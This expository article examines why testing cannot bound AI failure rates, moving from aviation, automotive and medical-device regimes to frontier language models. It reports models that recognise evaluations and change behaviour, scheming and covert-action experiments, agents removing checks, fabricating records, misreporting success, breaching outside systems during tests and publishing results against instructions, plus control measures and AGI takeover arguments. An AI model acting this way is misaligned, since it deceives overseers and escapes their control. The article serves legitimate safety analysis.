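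After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This reporting works for a pump that stops but poorly for a classifier that slowly becomes less accurate, because a doctor who trusts a wrong "healthy" result may never learn that the device missed something. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance in use, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure that performance. Neither step created a general duty to collect diagnoses and recalculate the error rate.

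### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider, usually the developer, must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this. The article also covers attacks such as the poisoning of training data, and it requires that systems that continue to learn do not reinforce their own biased outputs.

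The article does not define a domain or set a number. The domain comes from other articles, which require providers to state the intended purpose and to use data that reflect the geographical and behavioural setting of that use. An accuracy of 95% on Italian job applications would therefore be weak support for a recruitment tool intended for Finland. Providers must test the system against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand. After release, they must collect and analyse data on its performance and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

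The word "appropriate" leaves much to technical standards, which European standards bodies are still developing. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal benefits from a presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards ran late, and this was a main reason for postponing the duties. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are:

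- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 15 applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Act amends the laws for those industries so that the authorities must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules on AI. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is the first result. Aircraft makers will therefore have to meet EASA's much more detailed versions of Article 15's general requirements.

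### The regimes compared

The table is current as of October 2026. It leaves out ED-324/ARP6983 and the UN's general regulation on automated driving, neither of which is in force.

| Regime | Status | How the domain is fixed | Evidence inside it | At the edge | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Parameters, ranges and dependencies | Representative data, generalisation bounds, robustness tests | Monitors, with a person able to take over | Recorded data, checks for drift, no learning in service |
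| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Intended function and its limits | Tests of known scenarios, search for unknown ones | Warning, reduced function or stop | Watch for new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Inputs the component must handle | Dataset checks, model tests, assurance argument | Safety measures planned for operation | Watch for changed inputs |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | ODD in the safety case | Safety case with independent assessment | Argument that the vehicle detects and handles the exit | Indicators tied to safety claims |
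| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Type of road and maximum speed | Audit and prescribed performance tests | Request to the driver, then a controlled stop | Monitoring and reports of critical incidents |
| FDA device rules | Binding law with non-binding guidance | Intended use and patients | Performance or clinical studies | Warnings on the label and the clinician's judgement | Incident reports, updates under an authorised plan |
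| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Intended purpose and setting | Declared accuracy, representative data, tests against preset thresholds | Resilience to errors, human oversight | Performance monitoring and incident reports |

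## Testing general-purpose AI models before deployment

The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices start from a stated use. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have no stated use from which testers could choose the conditions to include. The same model may help one customer draft a will and another repair a bank's payment software.

### Why these models have no fixed ODD

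Users choose the tasks a general-purpose model performs. A developer can ban some uses and train the model to refuse them, but a set of bans is not an operational design domain (ODD), because it leaves every other use allowed, and nobody can list those uses in full.

Many people use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools to run programs, search the web or send messages. An agent's actions determine much of what it encounters next. If it opens a file, the contents become its next input, and if it logs in to a server, the server's state becomes one of its operating conditions. Two agents with the same instructions can therefore face quite different conditions.

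Each release also changes how people use the models, because they give better models harder work. A company that gave last year's model ten-minute jobs may let the new one work all night. The operational profile drawn from the old model's usage records is then already out of date when the new model goes on sale.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, states that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and treats evaluations as proxies. Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.

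### What tests and deployment sample

An evaluation before release is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers often write the tasks because an earlier model failed at something similar. They make dangerous situations more common than in real use, as engineers do with simulated cyclists, but they cannot correct for this because they do not know how often those situations really occur. A model that fails 5% of such a test could fail far more or far less often in use.

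Deployed models also receive far more queries than their evaluations contain. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real queries, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that would still allow about 3 million daily failures.

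In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the problem an "evaluation gap" and conclude that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). They also warn that some models can now tell whether they are being evaluated or deployed and change their behaviour accordingly (reported in AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

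### When a model can recognise a test

A steel rod bends the same way in a testing machine as in a building, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and limited pollution mainly during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that rule, but a language model can learn a similar one in training without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

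Suppose a model treats a share a of tests, and a share b of real uses, as tests. It fails at a rate f_T when it treats a task as a test and f_R when it treats it as real. If nothing else differs, then

failure rate in tests = a · f_T + (1 − a) · f_R

failure rate in use = b · f_T + (1 − b) · f_R

If a model classifies a = 80% of tests and b = 10% of real tasks as tests, and fails f_T = 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and f_R = 10% of the others, it fails 2.8% of tests and 9.1% of real tasks. The gap is (a − b)(f_R − f_T), and more tests of the same kind do not reduce it. Developers can close it by making tests that look like real use, so that a equals b, or by training the model to behave the same way whether or not it classifies a task as a test, so that f_T equals f_R.

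A slightly artificial picture of a runway may not harm a camera network's performance if the artificial details are irrelevant to finding the runway, but a capable language model can use any artificial detail as evidence that it is being tested. Training can also widen the gap between f_T and f_R. If developers train a model on test-like tasks until the failures disappear, they may reduce f_T without changing f_R.

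### The OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment

OpenAI encountered this difficulty in an experiment with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers measured it indirectly by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

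Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, and on an OpenAI test made of conversations that represent real ChatGPT use. Different researchers had built the 26 evaluations independently of the training tasks, so that they would be out of distribution.

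| Test | Deception before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluations, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 30-fold |
| 26 evaluations, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 30-fold |
| Conversations representing real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

OpenAI warns that the reductions are not directly comparable because it measured deception differently in the conversations. It also says it does not fully understand why the reduction there was smaller. Evaluation awareness is one possible reason. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks.

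The anti-deception training also made the models mention tests more often, as did ordinary capability training. Some of the 30-fold drop may therefore be a drop in f_T alone. The 26 evaluations differed from the training tasks in subject and design, but both were artificial.

### Measurements from 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. In an audit reported in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether its awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed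 behaviour. Without one, readers do not know whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did measure an effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

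Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings they come across during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested.

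Success depended more on what a model thought the test was for than on whether it recognised a test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model identified the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because it took the warning for a trap and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt. Telling the model only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also hinted at a purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect.

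Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, their result rules out a simple correction, because developers cannot add a safety margin for evaluation awareness without knowing which way it shifts test results. The test remained somewhat useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. Similarly, the ranking of image networks held when ImageNet was rebuilt.

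Measuring a model's awareness of being tested is difficult. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in deployment, except in a test of attempts to defeat its restrictions. This is encouraging, but the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats such remarks as a lower bound on awareness. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

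Researchers can instead ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* cites an earlier benchmark with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models, in which the AUC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. But a model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it while working. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

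### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Even if a model treated tests and real use alike, a failure could be too rare to appear in a test and still occur often in deployment. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures. They use the fact that the same query can produce a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on another. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

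Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that in many cases Q(n) grows with n according to

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the formula holds, the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that it assumes for the highest scores.

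Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent's size falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of queries grows tenfold. The method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, so it predicts a probability of at least 10^(−2.25), or 0.56%, for one query in 10,000, and about 2.1% for one in 100,000. If the same curve describes all the queries, a developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries has less than a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. The chance that it occurs at least once in 100,000 deployment queries is about 50%.

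Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
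|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of those errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

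They also forecast whether a model given different standing instructions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent with real tools.

The forecasts covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. More importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new applications. The fitted line also can't be used to predict failures with a different cause. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to a payment system, and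 no test query provides one, the highest test scores can't be used to predict that failure, just as the steel rod's shortening couldn't be used to predict buckling.

Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to do this. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Finding a failure this way shows that it is possible, but not how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones they were not designed to find.

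### Tests built from real use

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of how people have used earlier models. Anthropic has seeded some test scenarios with real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic does not expect this to be enough, and accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

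The records don't include replies to steps the old model never took. When the new model takes such a step, the developer has to simulate what the file, website or colleague would have returned. OpenAI has found that inconsistencies in these simulated replies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. More capable models detect more of these inconsistencies, so a simulation that is realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

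Models can also recognize some tests by their subject. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test transcripts with the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming agent. It distinguishes clues in the environment, which developers can remove, from clues in the task. Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably do not yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are.

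Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring behaviour in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The rates also describe models that people were already using, so they came too late to inform the decision to release those models.

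### Releasing in stages

Developers can first give a new model to a few users and monitor it, much as test pilots gradually expand an aircraft's flight envelope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this approach for a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because individual steps could look acceptable even when the outcome was not.

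OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are useful evidence about failures that had already happened, but weak evidence about new ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence could expect only a 50% chance that another period of the same length would pass without a serious failure.

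By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release to customers (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The weakness of this approach is that the users change at each stage. OpenAI's employees probably use a model mostly for programming and research, while customers may ask it for medical advice or let it manage their accounts. If employees never use the model for a certain kind of task, their experience can't bound how often the model fails at it. Staged release also assumes that people can recover from the first serious failure at each stage, which critics doubt for superhuman AI.

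### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, news emerged that tests of AI models had caused harm outside the companies running them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems, in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

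Testers assume that a simulated environment will confine the model and keep real systems out of its reach. These assumptions proved false, although they concerned the test equipment and not the model. An environment that has contained weaker models may not contain a stronger one. In another internal evaluation, an OpenAI model published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI says that earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. Their runs had therefore barely tested the environment, just as the flights of Ariane 4 had never brought the inertial unit near its overflow.

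A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test may do things there that it would otherwise avoid. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and act as if the consequences may be real.

OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face breach and rebuilt its research systems. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training still gained limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company now considers it responsible to train the most capable models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test systems.

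Stronger isolation makes tests safer but less realistic. Models that will have internet access after deployment are now trained and first tested without it. Developers must then predict online behaviour from offline tests, and the missing connection gives a model one more clue that it is being tested.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

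The guidelines ask developers to show how they will keep a model aligned, contained and monitored during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should check the training data for such flaws.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
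- They should attack their own test environments repeatedly with versions of the model in training.
- They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and monitor those actions live.

Several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The threshold for recognising tests is the most novel requirement, but its value depends on how developers measure recognition. A developer that counts only what models write about being tested could meet the threshold with a model that recognises tests without mentioning them.

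The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case for deployment has to apply to a given context. During training, the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections, so it can describe the context fairly completely. After release, customers choose most of these, so the developer would have to defend a claim about conditions nobody has listed.

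In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Outside assessors should find it easier than OpenAI's staff to challenge these claims. However, thezvi notes that the assessors lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports.

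Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer should show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass set levels of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would define these levels partly by how well a model predicts text, and have not said who would enforce them. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published on this measure, because the scores depend on the company's internal code.

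## The argument about AI that cannot be tested in the conditions that matter

OpenAI's safety cases and outside assessors depend on tests that people can survive if the model misbehaves. Some researchers argue that no number of such tests could justify relying on an AI powerful enough to take control from humanity. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their argument runs as follows:

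1. People are justified in relying on a complex system only if they can calculate how it will behave in the conditions of use, or have close precedents for its behaviour there.
2. An AI that could seize control would have options that no safe test contains, so there is no close precedent for what it would do with them.
3. Nobody can yet calculate what such an AI would do.
4. Nobody is therefore justified in relying on one.

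If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The conclusion is about evidence, so someone could accept it and still expect the AI to behave well, just as they might expect an untested bridge to hold.

The argument also depends on how much confidence "relying" requires. Two of its best-known supporters, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask for far less confidence than aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares asks for 50% confidence in a good outcome.

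Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore not demanding proof, but a low standard makes the first premise harder to defend, because people often reach 50% confidence without a calculation or a close precedent. At that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares also need positive reasons to expect harm, such as the claim that power and resources help an AI achieve almost any goal. Someone who wants safety odds like aviation's needs only the argument about testing.

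### Soares's three grounds for confidence

Soares sorts the possible reasons for confidence in an AGI just before its launch into three groups. With output evaluation, people check what the AI plans to do before it acts. With cognitive interpretability, they understand its reasoning well enough to know that it is not aiming at harm, even if they cannot predict each action. With heavy precedent, the AI has already done many similar tasks and its developers have fixed the faults.

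Interpretability resembles calculation, and heavy precedent resembles testing. Output evaluation resembles neither, but it sometimes works, as when a small program checks an AI's proof. The first premise covers only calculation and testing, so it is too narrow unless "calculate" includes checking outputs one at a time.

Soares doubts that people could check an AI's plan ambitious enough to end the danger from other AI systems. If the AI produced DNA sequences that supposedly encoded a microscopic factory, reviewers could hardly confirm that the sequences did nothing else. A real plan would also branch, because the AI might build a laboratory, run experiments and choose its next step based on the results. Reviewers would then have to approve decisions the AI had not yet made.

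John Wentworth gives a similar example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and the experiment that would settle it is dangerous.

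Soares also rejects heavy precedent, because he knows of no task that would both end the danger and have harmless versions to practise on. He considers interpretability the least hopeless of the three.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the second premise in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone "Before", and the period when it could do so if it preferred to "After". Developers can test the AI and survive its failures Before. They have to align it then, and the alignment has to hold After.

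They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. Bob might behave well there and still, once he commanded the army, order it to intimidate parliament.

Tests cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate in a class of use that they leave out. The same problem that arises when an operational profile changes therefore arises here, because every safe test leaves out the conditions that matter.

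Developers could try to make an AI believe that it has a chance to take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI developers can fool is less capable than the one they need to know about. An AI that has built a weapon and understands it in detail is also in a different position from one that has only been told about a weapon. Current models can already recognise some tests. Developers might use a theory of how the AI thinks to identify simulations that resemble the real situation closely enough, but nobody could test that theory on an AI able to take over without risking a takeover.

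A theory can succeed almost everywhere and still fail in a new regime, as Newtonian mechanics did. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is too low by only about 0.3 parts per million at the top speed of the Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true energy. One of the few early warnings was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator who has to forbid an interstellar delivery because of this discrepancy, despite the theory's successes. The example shows that extrapolation can fail, but not how often it does, and Newton's laws also extended correctly from falling objects to planets.

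### Engineering that works the first time

Engineers do sometimes succeed without a test in the real conditions. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) describes a sensor and electronics package that his former colleagues at an engineering firm built for the Parker Solar Probe. The package had to work inside the Sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers could test it for heat and radiation on the ground but could not try it in space first, and it worked on the first attempt.

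Byrnes did not work on the device himself and does not claim to be an expert. He describes the practices behind such projects:

- Engineers know exactly what the device must do and in which conditions.
- They have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including the effects of a part failing.
- They compare these models with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce many measurements instead of a simple pass or fail, so a mismatch can reveal something the models leave out.
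- They check each requirement throughout design and construction, and analyse faults and near misses.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from refining and chemicals, also describes investigating incidents and near misses as part of reliability engineering. Investigators can learn from a refinery fire because most of the industry survives it.

Byrnes considers these practices necessary for AGI but sees no way to apply them yet. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AGI would be valuable because it could do work that nobody had described, so its developers could not list the right action for every situation.

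But once AGIs can spread around the world and entrench their power, they have to behave acceptably the first time, as the probe's sensor had to. Byrnes suggests that a specification might describe an AGI's motivation instead of its actions. He admits he does not know how to write one or test an AGI against it, and he doubts AI companies have the culture or the time for this work.

### Achiam's case for written specifications

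Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that people could make AI safe by adopting the best practices of other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation listing specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each application area.

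Developers have moved in this direction. One commenter on Byrnes's post observes that much of the safety work on current chatbots is writing a long specification for how the model should answer questions about topics such as medicine or bioweapons. Achiam's proposal is most convincing for uses like these, because testers can compare the model's answers with a written rule.

Byrnes replies that a longer list of rules will not make an AGI safe. If the AGI follows only the letter of the rules, it will find loopholes. If it follows their spirit, he argues, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. The second point seems too quick, because well-meaning people disagree about what is bad, and a written rule can tell a doctor, for example, when to break a patient's confidence. A specification could give the same kind of guidance to an AGI that was already trying to comply, but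 it could not make the AGI try to comply.

Other commenters look for smaller problems that engineers could solve now. One suggests making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a dry indoor track at less than 10 km/h and then driving it fast in cold rain. The car may be very reliable on the track, but that is little evidence of its robustness to new conditions.

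Another commenter recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could happen, rather than every correct action. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. A third commenter suggests starting from the law, which already forbids many harmful acts. Both ideas avoid the impossible task of specifying how to run a new kind of business. But someone still has to recognise the dangerous states, and Byrnes points out that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even "don't break the law".

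Troynikov wants engineers to concentrate on physical quantities they understand, such as electricity and computing power. They could build a switch that cuts power to a data centre even if they didn't understand the AI running there. This is a sensible precaution, and engineers could make the switch very reliable, but it protects people only if they use it in time and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere.

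Redundancy might help if, say, 99.9% of a data centre's AI systems were aligned and could police the rest. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they may all fail on the same input, as the two inertial units did on Flight 501.

### Medicines and people in new roles

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. They can justify this without a calculation because clinical trials are a close precedent, so the case does not refute the first premise. Later patients take the same drug at similar doses and have much the same biology as the patients in the trials. The precedent is weaker outside the tested group. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women without adequate evidence that it was safe for the fetus, and thousands of children were born with severe defects as a result.

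Medicines also harm patients one at a time. Trials may miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 2,000, but doctors may notice the deaths after release, and regulators can withdraw the drug. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings like this, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. The paper proposes finding examples that make a model fail and training it on them, but developers cannot safely include a real opportunity to seize control among those examples.

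People in new roles are a harder case for the first premise. A country may give command of its armed forces to a president who has never held such power, and nobody can calculate what she will do. Her record in lesser offices helps, though Bob's term as mock dictator shows the limits of such a record.

The best reply is that voters can learn from the many leaders who have held similar offices, because a new president shares their biology and much of their culture. Voters also rely on courts, elections and officers who can refuse unlawful orders. Many rulers who escaped such limits abused their power. No AI has yet been in a position to take over the world, so there are no earlier cases to learn from, and the usual limits would no longer restrain an AI that could seize control.

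Supporters of current methods could answer that language models learn from human writing and so share much of human culture. A commenter on Soares's essay *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that models must understand abstract ideas such as freedom, because developers can use these ideas in training to get the behaviour they want. The commenter sees no support for the claim that a model understands these ideas but does not care about them. The success of this training is reasonable evidence about how a model behaves in the situations where people have observed it. The behaviour may not continue in other situations, just as a person can understand freedom, respect it for years and abandon it after gaining power.

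### Gradual progress with feedback

Another reply to the argument is that AI will improve gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can observe it, correct its faults and use it as a close precedent for the next. An AI inclined to seize power might also try smaller thefts or escapes first, and people could learn from those that failed. People survived the breach at Hugging Face, for example, and OpenAI rebuilt its research systems afterwards.

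The Wright brothers learned this way. According to the commenter on Soares's essay, they came to doubt the published data on wings, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 designs. By the end of 1902 they had made over a thousand glides and had a glider they could steer in all three axes. They added an engine only after they had gained this understanding by building better gliders.

The same commenter describes a small case from AI in which developers trained a model to get more yeses from an evaluator model, which judged text by answering yes or no. Because the word "yes" in a text made the evaluator more likely to answer yes, the trained model began to agree more often and eventually wrote nothing but "yes". The developers noticed and found several remedies, including averaging the model's weights with those of the original model. The commenter says this would obviously not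 work for a superintelligent model, because the developers would already have created a misaligned one.

Byrnes argues that small steps do not solve the problem. Suppose physicists fear that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere, so they first test one with a tenth of the planned yield and then one with a fifth. If both explode safely, the physicists still learn little about whether there is a threshold at a higher yield. Similarly, the steel rod would carry 3.7 and 3.8 kN and then collapse at about 3.9.

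Small steps are more useful if engineers know what to measure, such as how far the rod bows or the damping of an aircraft's wing. Manhattan Project physicists used calculation to rule out igniting the atmosphere. To rely on gradual progress, AI developers need a theory that allows similar calculations, or a measurement that worsens while failures are still survivable. Nobody has shown that any measurement of AI models would reliably give such warning of a takeover.

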